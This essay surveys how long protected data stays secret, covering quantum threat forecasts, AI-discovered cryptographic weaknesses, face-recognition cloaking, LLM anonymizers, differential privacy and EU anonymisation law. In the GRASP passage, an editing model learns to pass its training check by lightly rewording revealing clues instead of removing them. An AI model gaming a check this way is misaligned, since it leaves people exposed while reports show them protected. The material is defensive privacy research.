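One-time pads need no estimate of *z*. If an attacker sees five encrypted digits, every possible five-digit message fits them equally well under some key, so the digits give no information about which message was sent. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte must therefore first securely share a gigabyte of random digits, so hardly anybody uses the method.

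Secret sharing gives similar protection to stored files. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a file among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it, while any two learn nothing about its contents, however powerful their computers. The owner has to trust that no three custodians will cooperate or be hacked. Such proofs also assume that people follow the procedure, and Venona showed that they sometimes don't. Differential privacy offers a similar guarantee for published statistics, since its limit on what the output reveals about one person holds however much computing power an attacker has.

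### Estimates and deadlines in late 2026

The most regular forecasts of *z* come from a yearly survey in which experts choose ranges for the probability that a quantum computer able to break today's public-key encryption will exist by a certain time. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported an average probability within ten years of about 19% using the lower ends of the ranges and 34% using the upper ends. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published by Mosca and Piani in March 2026, surveyed 26 experts. The ten-year estimate had risen to between 28% and 49%, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Global Risk Institute, 2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells products for switching to quantum-safe encryption.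 The estimates are the experts' own, but many of them also work on building quantum computers.

Quantum computers are still far too small to break RSA encryption. IBM's Condor processor, the example ISC2 gives, has 1,121 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. But better methods have cut the number of qubits needed by at least 95%, without any improvement in the hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours would take 20 million qubits, and Gidney has since found a way to break one with fewer than a million.

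Governments have set deadlines before experts agree. A US executive order of June 2026 brought forward the switch to post-quantum encryption, and Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told federal agencies how to carry it out. News reports give the federal deadline as either 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*) or 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, give the fullest account and report that the order sets separate dates for different systems and uses.

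| Who has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new equipment for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | first half of 2027 |
| Google, for its own systems | 2029 |
| US agencies' most important systems: exchanging encryption keys | 2030 |
| US agencies' most important systems: digital signatures | 2031 |
| US agencies' other systems | 2035 |

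It makes sense to change encryption before signatures, because an attacker can record an encrypted message now and read it in 2040, but a signature forged in 2040 is useful only if somebody still accepts the old kind of signature. Other countries have similar plans. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counted these plans across 24 jurisdictions in October and noted that regulators keep setting earlier dates.

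### What AI has found in cryptography

Recent AI results have given cryptographers another reason to doubt their estimates of *z*. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had needed only a few hours on one server to break two test keys for HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. A separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked the same scheme with a different mathematical method. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) adds that Mythos also improved on the best attack, unbeaten since 2013, against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, weakened to seven of its ten rounds. The improved attack is not a practical threat because it requires 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted texts of the attacker's choosing.

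On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, with an added structure that makes them faster to use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, explains why the result matters in theory but not yet in practice. If a system has a fixed number of structured blocks of size *n*, the attack takes roughly *n*^(log *n*) steps, which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and add blocks for more security, and the number of steps rises very quickly with the number of blocks. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

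CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not enough to threaten real systems. It still recommends switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less work. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards, but said cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections.

The most worrying findings are still secret. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, but said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned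 to change their own systems in several years, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, just as retinal photographs always contained signs of a patient's sex. An organisation that estimated *z* only from the size of quantum computers would have had no warning.

### How good have the forecasts been?

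A famous forecast in cryptography greatly overestimated how long a message would stay secret. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* offered $100 to anyone who could read a message encrypted with RSA, which meant finding the two prime factors of a 129-digit number. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994, some 600 volunteers decrypted the message after running about 1,600 computers for eight months.

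A much better forecast was possible almost at once. When Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published their full description of RSA in 1978, they gave a formula for the number of steps that the best factoring method they knew would need:

steps = e^√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*)

For the 129-digit number, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 20,000 years on one computer taking a million steps a second. A thousand such computers would need 20 years, and computers were rapidly getting faster. Someone who used the formula and allowed for many machines would therefore have expected the message to stay secret for decades at most.

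Forecasts have generally been accurate when the attacker only needed more computing power. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that the key in DES, the new US encryption standard, was too short. They estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day by trying every possibility. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation used the same method to find a key in under three days, with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

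New methods have been much harder to foresee. SIKE, another candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, used a design that cryptographers had studied since 2011. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer, using a theorem from 1997. A forecaster extending the trend in earlier attacks on SIKE would not have predicted this.

It is too early to judge most of the quantum forecasts. According to Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, in April 2015 Mosca gave a 1-in-7 chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key encryption by 2026 and a 1-in-2 chance by 2031. No such break is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence for the forecast, which gave a 6-in-7 chance of no break by 2026. In the latest survey, the estimated chance is 28% to 49% by about 2035. The average expert therefore expects the machine later than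 Mosca did in 2015, even though the survey's estimates have recently risen.

This record fits the distinction between known inferences becoming cheaper and new ones becoming possible. A publisher can forecast the falling price of a known attack about as well as Diffie and Hellman did, but has no better method than SIKE's designers had for predicting an unknown one. New attacks still surprise cryptographers, even though they have done more than anyone to invite attacks on their own work.

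### Does the same planning work for released data?

A stranger can store a published file as easily as an encrypted one, and doesn't have to intercept the published file first. How long a sensitive attribute must stay secret corresponds to *x*. In both cases, attackers mostly improve, because they keep every method they learn.

To read an encrypted message without the key, an attacker has to solve a mathematical problem, and cryptographers can calculate how many steps the best known method takes. A published interview, by contrast, is already readable, and the interviewee stays anonymous only as long as readers lack the skill, knowledge or patience to identify them. Nobody can express that protection as a security level in bits. The absence of a known break is also weaker evidence of safety for a dataset than for an encryption scheme. Thousands of specialists have tried to break RSA for almost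 fifty years, while perhaps nobody has ever tried to identify the people in a given hospital file.

A publisher can't encrypt data it has already released. After the warnings of December 2026, a bank could quickly replace its encryption and protect at least its future messages. A similar warning about language models would not have helped the people in the AOL search file, because strangers already had it in readable form.

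*y* therefore has no counterpart for a file that is already public. With *y* gone, Mosca's inequality becomes

*x* > *z*

where *x* is the secrecy lifetime and *z* is the number of years from release until the inference works. If a diagnosis could harm a patient for 40 years and a model will be able to infer it in 15, the patient is exposed for 25 years, and nothing the publisher does after release can shorten that. The hospital with the recorded traffic was in the same position. A court that publishes new rulings every week does have something like *y*, the time it needs to change its redaction rules, but changing them protects only the people in future rulings.

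Even *z* has a less definite meaning for released data. A broken encryption key usually opens everything it protected, and the attacker knows it is right because the text becomes readable. Inference exposes people gradually and may be wrong. Within a year of Anthropic's release of 1,250 interviews, agents had repeatedly produced the same name for 43 participants. If those names are right, *z* was less than a year for those 43 people, while for the others nobody knows it. A publisher therefore has to think about a separate *x* and *z* for each person *i*, and the expected number of people exposed while it still matters is

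Σ *P*(*z*ᵢ < *x*ᵢ)

The sum adds each person's probability that the inference will work before the secrecy lifetime ends. It also depends on what counts as working. A blackmailer may want to be 90% sure before contacting someone, while an employer may reject applicants on a 15% chance of illness, so *z* arrives earlier for the employer. One advantage of gradual exposure over a broken key is that the first success doesn't expose everybody. But the publisher has no single date to plan for and often won't learn that anything has happened.

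### Public blockchains

A public blockchain is partly like an encrypted system and partly like released data. It is a shared record of transactions, such as Bitcoin payments, and anyone can keep a complete copy. *Harvest Now Decrypt Later* (2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, concludes that Bitcoin's maintainers could protect the network from quantum computers by changing its cryptography, but could not restore the privacy of transactions already recorded. An attacker may have copied the old record before the change. Mosca's original inequality therefore applies to future transactions, which a faster changeover would help protect, and the version without *y* applies to past ones.

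Much of the Bitcoin record is also readable today, including the amount of each payment and the addresses involved, which serve as pseudonyms. If one payment draws money from two addresses, the same person probably controls both, and analysts have used this clue for years to group addresses. Once a shop or an exchange connects a name to one address, analysts may be able to attach that name to the whole group. Changing the cryptography does not prevent this, because analysts don't need to break it.

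## Which protections still work when the attacker improves?

Some protections work only because attackers aren't yet good enough to get past them. For example, a photo can be altered so that face-recognition software misreads it, but the face is still in the photo. Other protections don't depend on the attacker's skill, because the publisher has deleted the information, hidden it in random noise, or kept the data from the attacker. For a file that strangers can keep for decades, this difference matters more than how well a protection works on the day of release.

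### Altering photos to confuse face recognition

Companies collect photos from the web to build face-recognition systems. Fawkes, a free program for resisting this, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Before posting a photo, the user runs it through Fawkes, which makes changes that other people hardly notice. A system that learns the user's face from altered photos should learn the wrong features and then fail to recognise the user in an unaltered photo, such as a stalker's snapshot or a frame from a security camera. LowKey, a similar tool, appeared in January 2021.

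Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, describe the contest between users and companies as a game in rounds:

1. The user alters some photos with the best tool available and posts them.
2. The company copies the photos and adds them to those from earlier rounds. The user can no longer change the copies.
3. The company trains a system on any of the photos it has collected, by any method it likes, and uses it on unaltered photos.
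4. Either side may change its method before the next round.

The company has to overcome the alterations only once, because a method that works on its older photos lets it train on those and ignore everything posted later. Faces change slowly enough that a system that learned a face at 20 can still recognise it at 30. The company doesn't have to study the tool, since it can wait until somebody builds a better face-recognition system and run that on the old photos. The user's alterations have to fool every system built in the meantime.

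The researchers tested the tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They altered all the "posted" photos of one person at a time and measured how often a system failed to recognise that person in new photos. The tools worked against an older system called WebFace, which failed 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who had used no tool. Other systems gave very different results.

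| Tool | Released | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, original version | July 2020 | WebFace, which its developers had designed it to fool | every other system tested |
| LowKey | January 2021 | the established systems and MagFace (March 2021) | a system based on CLIP (January 2021) |
| Fawkes, updated version | April 2021 | the established systems | MagFace and the CLIP system |

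CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI, which the researchers adapted to faces themselves. Attackers didn't always have to wait for newer systems. The original Fawkes failed even against systems older than itself, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. A separate experiment with ordinary images better isolates the effect of time. The researchers altered images to fool four leading image-recognition models of 2015, then tested the images on models from other years. The alterations worked well on models from around 2015 but hardly at all on much later ones.

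Switching to a better tool did little to protect people who had already posted photos. The updated Fawkes fooled a facial recognition system called Celeb1M every time if users had altered all their photos with it, but only 6% of the time if they had altered half of them with the original version instead. A single unaltered photo online could also weaken the protection considerably, and most people already have unaltered photos online.

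A company that doesn't want to wait can download the tool, alter photos of people it already knows, and train its system to treat the altered and unaltered versions as the same face. After this training, the system recognised people who used the tool as easily as it recognised everyone else. The researchers also trained a model that detected altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so using the tool could draw attention to people trying to avoid it.

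The test used tidy photos and only one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice. But it counted only the system's first answer, while police looking for a suspect might accept a list of 50 names. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that such tools can leave people worse off, because someone who would have kept their photos offline may post them, believing the tool protects them. They think only legislation can help.

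Whether a protection works depends more on who acts last, the defender or the attacker, than on the quality of the tool. Someone who wears makeup or glasses designed to fool a camera acts after the company has chosen its system, and can try a different disguise tomorrow. A publisher has to protect data before the attacker chooses a system, and can't change the protection on copies already released.

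### Redacting and rewriting text

Ordinary redaction software blacks out names, places, dates and similar details, but it misses clues that don't look like personal details. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented comment about Belgian beer containing the word "yebo", Zulu for "yes". Microsoft's Azure redaction tool hid "Belgian" but left "yebo", and GPT-4 still placed the writer in South Africa. Blacking out a detail may also fail if someone can work it out from the rest of the text. Li found that an agent with web search could easily recover some of what Anthropic had redacted from its interviews.

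The researchers proposed to use the attacker's own abilities for protection, in a loop:

1. One language model reads the text, guesses the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used.
2. A second model edits the text to remove those clues or make them more general, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The first model reads only the edited version and guesses again.
4. The loop stops when the first model has no guesses left, or after a fixed number of rounds.

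In the beer example, the editing model replaced "yebo" with "indeed" and removed a mention of coastal winds. The next guesses were the United States, Canada and Australia.

They tested the method on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study, with GPT-4 as the attacker.

| Version of the text | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Redacted with Azure | 66.3% |
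| Three rounds of the loop | 45.3% |
| Five rounds of the loop | 41.6% |

When GPT-4 edited the texts for five rounds without seeing the guesses from step 1, it protected them less than two rounds of the full loop did. The loop also removed specific facts more reliably than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. Some of the remaining guesses rely on the topic alone. Someone who writes about which lipstick they like is probably a woman, and an editor can't prevent that guess without changing the subject.

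Sending private text to a company's model to be anonymized is itself a risk, so Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a small model called SEAL to anonymize text on the user's own computer. Asked to hide that a writer is a software developer, SEAL changed "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which removed the clue but also the humor. On invented comments, three rounds of SEAL reduced GPT-4's accuracy at inferring personal details from 62.5% to 26.3%. On a harder set, where the clues were in the context rather than in particular words, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 50.5%.

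*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) improved on this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good rewrites instead of having it copy examples. At GRASP's most protective setting, a newer attacker, GLM-5, inferred 19.5% of the attributes from the ordinary comments and 33.2% from the harder ones. But the rewrites scored only 0.42 and 0.36 out of 1 for keeping the original meaning, which would make them useless for most research. The method in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) preserved much more meaning by keeping the details that a writer needs to make their point and removing the others. It reduced an attacker's accuracy on Reddit texts from 65.0% to 35.3% and scored 0.96 for meaning. Different models judged the two methods, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

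One GRASP experiment shows how a rewrite can pass a test without being safe. When the training penalised the editing model only for the attacker's correct guesses, the editing model learned to keep the revealing clue and reword it just enough to mislead the weak attacker used in training. GLM-5 was often not misled, and inferred 43.0% of the attributes from the harder comments. When the training penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, the editing model had to delete the clue, and GLM-5 inferred only 37.7%. On the ordinary comments, the difference was under two percentage points.

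As with photos, misleading an attacker about a text leaves the information there for a better model to find. After rewriting a text, a publisher should therefore check that the clue is gone, not only that the testing model guesses wrong.

People who rewrite their own texts to prevent an inference often leave in the clue it depends on. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 28% of participants' rewrites succeeded. They did better than Rescriber, a tool made for this purpose, but worse than ChatGPT. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective. They had more success when they replaced a detail with something more general or made it ambiguous.

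### Have researchers tested old rewrites against newer models?

None of these studies ran the obvious experiment, which is to take texts that a model rewrote in 2024 and attack them with the best model of 2026. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh come closest, because they tested SEAL as well as their own method, apparently on the same comments that SEAL's developers used. The table compares their results with those of Kim and colleagues.

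| Comments | GPT-4 as attacker (2025) | GLM-5 as attacker (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Ordinary, rewritten by SEAL | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| Harder, original | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Harder, rewritten by SEAL | 50.5% | 42.0% |

The rewrites seem to have held up, since GLM-5 found about as much in them as GPT-4 did. But GLM-5 was no better than GPT-4 even on the original comments, so the comparison doesn't show what a stronger attacker would find. The two studies may also have used rewrites from different rounds and scored the guesses differently.

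Staab and colleagues tested several models as attackers on the same rewrites, though all the models were available by 2024. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the larger Llama 3.1 model agreed closely for the first four rounds. After the fifth, GPT-4 rated its own rewrites about four percentage points safer than they were, which is a reason for publishers to use different models for rewriting and grading. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model missed much of what GPT-4 could infer, so a publisher who had tested a text with GPT-3.5 would have underestimated the danger from its immediate successor.

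Li and colleagues built a test that others could repeat every year. It starts from the 53 Anthropic interviews that their agent linked to a person or a small group. A publisher's method rewrites the interviews, and three models with web search then try to find the interviewees. This test is harder to pass than the ones above, where the attacker had only the text. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still listed robustness against attacks by language models as future work.

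Models that are better at inference are also better at finding clues to remove. Staab and colleagues found that in one family of models, each larger model edited better, and they argue that protection can keep pace with attacks. This may be true for unreleased texts, but a text released in 2024 keeps its 2024 rewrite, just as a posted photo keeps the version of Fawkes that was applied to it. The rewriting tools also protect only against the attacks their developers had in mind. SEAL and GRASP, for example, hide eight attributes, which don't include health or political views.

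### Differential privacy

Most tools for protecting text and photos have to fool an attacker. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much one person's data can change what the publisher releases. Suppose a clinic publishes the exact number of its patients with HIV, which is 42. An attacker who knows the status of every patient except Anna, and knows that 41 of them have HIV, can tell that Anna has it too. If the clinic adds random noise and publishes 43.6, the attacker can't tell whether the true number is 41 or 42.

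The definition, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) quote it in *Inferential or Differential*, compares two datasets *T* and *T*′ that differ in one record. A method *K* of producing results gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every possible output *x*,

Pr[*K*(*T*) = *x*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*T*′) = *x*]

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon). If ε is 1, then e^ε is about 2.72, so no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely with Anna's record as without it. The reverse also holds, because either dataset can be *T*.

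This puts a ceiling on what an attacker can conclude about whether Anna is in the data. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. The release can raise the odds to 2.72 to 9 at most, which is a probability of 23%. In general, a belief *p* can rise to no more than

e^ε·*p* / (e^ε·*p* + 1 − *p*)

Merely being in a dataset can be sensitive. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (Blumenstock and Kohli, 2023) describes a 2008 attack by Nils Homer and colleagues that used published averages from a genetic study to work out whether a particular person had taken part. Everyone in the study had the same disease, so taking part revealed the diagnosis.

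Better models can't raise the ceiling. Suppose an attacker in 2040 gives the clinic's table to an extremely capable model, which answers "Anna was a patient". Many tables might have led to that answer, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Each table is at most 2.72 times as likely if Anna was a patient as if she wasn't, so the same limit applies to the sum. This is true regardless of how the model works, how fast it is or when it was built. Researchers call this property "post-processing". New information from other sources may convince the attacker that Anna is in the data, but the table still can't multiply the odds by more than 2.72.

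Real datasets rarely have a known limit on what they could reveal, so a guarantee that the publisher can set in advance is very valuable, though it also has substantial drawbacks.

#### Noise and the choice of ε

For a count, the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise, √2/ε, and the ceiling for an attacker who starts with a belief of 10%.

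| ε | Highest possible belief | Typical error in a count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 14 people |
| 1 | 23% | 1.4 people |
| 2 | 45% | 0.7 people |
| 5 | 94% | 0.3 people |

An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 people with diabetes in a city, but it makes a count of 20 in a village useless. A publisher who wants accurate figures for small groups has to accept a higher ε. Blumenstock and Kohli report that there is no consensus on how to choose ε. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, 2026) know of no data protection authority that has set a value. They add that developers of large AI models often choose a high ε because a low one makes the predictions too imprecise. With ε at 5, the guarantee still holds whatever the attacker does, but it is very weak.

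#### Losses that add up

If a publisher releases one result with ε₁ and another with ε₂ from the same people's data, the total is ε₁ + ε₂. A clinic that publishes a new table every year with ε = 1 reaches a total of 10 after ten years. The attacker who started at 10% could then reach at most 99.96%. To keep the ten-year total at 1, the clinic would have to publish each table with ε = 0.1 and accept ten times as much noise. The losses also add up if Anna attends two clinics, and the clinics may not know about each other's releases.

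#### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the clinic protects each visit with ε = 0.1 and Anna has made 30, the limit for all her visits together is ε = 3, so an attacker who was 10% sure of something about her could become up to 69% sure. The limit also covers only the effect of her own data. If Anna caught an infection from her brother, his record is evidence about her too, so an attacker may learn more about her than the limit allows from her data alone.

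Software bugs can also break the guarantee. Auditors can look for bugs by planting records and checking whether an attacker detects those records more often than ε allows, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that a weak audit can miss a bug.

Differential privacy suits tables, averages and trained models, but it can't do much for an interview that a publisher wants to release nearly word for word. To meet the definition with a small ε, the published text would have to be almost as likely if the interviewee had never spoken, so it could keep hardly anything that person said. A publisher could instead release protected statistics about a thousand interviews, such as how many scientists distrust AI.

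### Inference from other people's data

Suppose a study shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer can then infer that a customer who smokes has a higher risk, and raise the premium. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the study's result would have been the same whether or not that customer took part.

Even if developers trained a language model with strict differential privacy, it could learn from thousands of other people that Melbourne is known for hook turns, and use this to infer that a commenter who mentions them lives there. Blumenstock and Kohli count inference from other people's data as a threat to privacy. In one of their examples, from 2009, researchers inferred Facebook users' sexual orientation from who their friends were. In another, from 2012, the retailer Target worked out that a teenage girl was pregnant because her purchases resembled those of other pregnant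 women.

People disagree about whether such inferences breach anyone's privacy. Ke Wang and colleagues quote an early defence of differential privacy based on the argument that people can't control what others' records reveal about them, even by retreating to "a high mountaintop cave". On this view, if learning that smokers get cancer breached every smoker's privacy, so would nearly all useful research on people.

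The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, showed that no useful database can guarantee this. Suppose an attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average woman in some country, but doesn't know the average. If a database publishes the average, the attacker learns her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

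Ke Wang and colleagues object that the harm to a person can be the same whether or not her own record caused it. In their example, anyone can query a hospital database and learn that it contains 100 women from Alice's postcode, 99 of whom have HIV. Anyone who knows that Alice is a patient there can infer that she almost certainly has HIV, and this would still be true if the hospital deleted her record. Differential privacy barely helps, because if the hospital adds noise with ε = 1 to each number, the share the attacker calculates will typically be within about two percentage points of the true 99%, and closer still for larger groups.

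They also point out that the hospital has some control, because it decides which questions the database answers. They doubt that the Terry Gross example proves much about real attackers, because someone who already knows that a person has taken ten times as many HIV tests as the average has learned something private before getting the average from any database.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a publisher is responsible for. If it is responsible only to the people in the file, it has done its duty once taking part makes almost no difference to them, but if it is also responsible for what strangers can do with the knowledge it releases, it has to consider people who never contributed anything. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation accept inference about the population at large, which favours the defenders' narrower view. But Blumenstock and Kohli cite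 research on African communities, some of which consider it a violation to share even statistics about the community with outsiders, however well the technology protects each member.

The size of the inference should matter too. The smoking study slightly changes what an insurer believes about millions of people, while the hospital's two numbers let someone infer the diagnoses of 100 women with near certainty. A hospital could refuse to answer the second question without giving up medical research.

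Ke Wang and colleagues propose limiting the inference directly by setting a maximum probability with which an attacker can infer each sensitive value. The maximum could be lower for HIV than for flu. Their method sorts patients into groups and publishes which diagnoses occur in each group without showing who has which. If a group contains two women, one with cancer and one with HIV, an attacker can infer only that each has a 50% chance of having HIV. But a neighbour who knows that the first woman has cancer can tell that the second has HIV. Wang and colleagues extend the method to resist this and one other known attack, but they still have to anticipate what the attacker knows. Differential privacy doesn't require this, but it guarantees less about what an attacker can learn overall.

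Even if everyone in a dataset is protected, a model could still learn from it how to infer things about other people, as with the X-rays labelled with race. Withholding the labels would help only if no similar labelled collection were already available for the attacker to train the model on.

### Keeping the data and controlling access

A publisher that never hands over the file can respond when attackers improve. In a *secure processing environment*, approved users analyse the data on the operator's computers. Brännvall and colleagues explain that the operator logs what users do, decides how much computing power they get and stops them from importing other data without permission. An analyst therefore can't simply load a voter list and join it to the hospital records, as Sweeney did with the Massachusetts file. Reviewers check every result before it leaves the environment, at a stage called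 the airlock.

A *query service* gives people even less. For instance, a company that has trained a model on patient records can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it questions. The company can limit who may ask, how often, and how detailed the answers are. If researchers discover a new attack, the company can tighten these limits, retrain the model or shut the service down.

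| What people receive | What the publisher can withdraw later |
|---|---|
| Records about individuals | Nothing |
| Tables and statistics | Nothing |
| A trained model to run themselves | Nothing |
| Access to a query service | Future access, but not answers already given |
| Access to a secure processing environment | Future access, but not results that have left |

Every result that passes the airlock is a small release, and an attacker can keep it until a better attack appears. Several results may be dangerous in combination even if each looks harmless. According to Blumenstock and Kohli, the US Census Bureau's tests showed that attackers could reconstruct individual records from its 2010 statistics, which compromised the privacy of 46% of the population. Limits on a query service can also fail. A customer can spread questions over many accounts, and Brännvall and colleagues note that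 some attacks succeed even if the service returns only a label, such as "high risk", without a confidence score.

The reviewers at the airlock therefore face the publisher's original problem, but for a table or a trained model instead of the whole file. Their big advantage over outsiders is that they know whose data went into the result, so they can attack it and check whether those people are detectable. But a failed attack may only mean that the test was weak. If a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000 and the result came from 1,000 people's data, chance alone would produce about one flag, and two or three would hardly stand out, so the test could miss several people who really are exposed.

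Reviewers can leave a safety margin by giving their test attacks extra information and computing power, but Brännvall and colleagues warn that this margin may not cover a better method of attack. For results that are released permanently, they see a formal guarantee such as differential privacy as the alternative. An operator can combine the two protections by keeping the detailed records internal and adding noise to the statistics it releases. It then has to keep a running total of ε across all projects that use the same records.

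If a patient withdraws consent after a hospital has given away a model trained on their data, the hospital can retrain its own copy without that data but can't change the copies that others hold. Retraining a large model is expensive, and it is hard to verify that cheaper methods of making a model "unlearn" someone have worked. Removing some people's records can also leave other people more exposed.

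Controlled access also depends on the operator's security. The protected records are often more detailed than anything the operator would publish, because researchers need the detail and nobody has added noise. If an intruder copies them, the operator has in effect released its most revealing version of the data to someone it can't identify.

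## What does the law require publishers to assume about future technology?

European privacy law requires anyone who calls data anonymous to consider technology that doesn't exist yet, but doesn't specify how many years ahead they must look. The main US rule for health data requires almost no forecasting. Whether data counts as anonymous matters because most privacy law doesn't apply to anonymous data. In the EU, for example, a publisher needs consent or another legal ground to release personal data, but not anonymous data.

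### The European test

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is anonymous if nobody can identify the people in it by means "reasonably likely to be used". The fullest official account of this test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, adopted on 7 July 2026. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The board had not published a final version by early December, so the details may change.

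A person is identified when they can be distinguished from others so that someone could treat them differently, even if their name is unknown. The board gives the example of a street camera that shows several people in black suits and several with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. Similarly, an advertiser that recognises the same unnamed visitor on several websites has identified that visitor.

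The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant. A method of identification doesn't count if it is impossible, if the law effectively prevents it, or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. Cheaper inference can therefore change the legal status of an unchanged file. If finding the person behind a forum account takes an investigator five hours, a publisher might argue that the effort is disproportionate, but that argument is much weaker if an agent can do it for $4. The EDPB notes that most known techniques already run on ordinary computers, and expects AI agents to make them cheaper.

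A publisher also has to allow for "reasonably foreseeable technological developments". The board doesn't define the phrase, but it probably covers a fall in the price of an existing attack. It is much harder to argue that it covers a signal no expert knows about, such as race in X-rays before 2022.

A publisher that releases data openly must consider what anyone who might get a copy could do with it. The board lists neighbours, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals as possible attackers, though publishers don't have to consider all of them in every case. A publisher can't rely on an attacker's lack of skill if the attacker could easily hire someone with the skill.

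The EDPB also warns publishers not to assume that nobody will want to identify the people in the data. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident, as when Claude linked artificial records to people during a routine analysis. Publishers may still compare the value of an identification to an attacker with the resources it would take. Contracts can add some protection, but the board doesn't treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one. Even a legal ban offers little protection if there is good evidence that the likely attackers would ignore it.

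### Three criteria for anonymous data

The board proposes to test data against three criteria. Data that meets all of them can safely count as anonymous.

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data is unique to one person. A file of 24-hour location tracks would almost certainly fail.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect the data with information about the same person elsewhere. The board thinks an opinion survey without demographic details would probably pass. This is reasonable for ticked boxes, but answers in prose could fail, because models can recognise some people's writing.
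- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests. Suppose a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, and another report shows that it has six engineers, five of whom earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

Because the board accepts inferences about the population at large, a bank's old loan records can meet the third criterion even if the bank uses them to judge new customers.

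If data fails a criterion, the publisher has to check whether the failure makes anyone identifiable, because failing doesn't automatically make the data personal. The check can consider what each likely recipient knows and can do, which the board calls the contextual approach. The board's simplified approach ignores differences between recipients and assumes that if a method exists, somebody can use it. Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified approach the natural choice for data that anyone may obtain.

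The risk of identification must be insignificant for every person in the dataset. An attack that identifies only one person can still count as successful if the attacker can tell which result to trust. A low average risk, like the one the Australian regulator found for patients in the published medical bills, would therefore not be enough. If a publisher doesn't separate the exposed records from the rest, the whole dataset counts as personal data.

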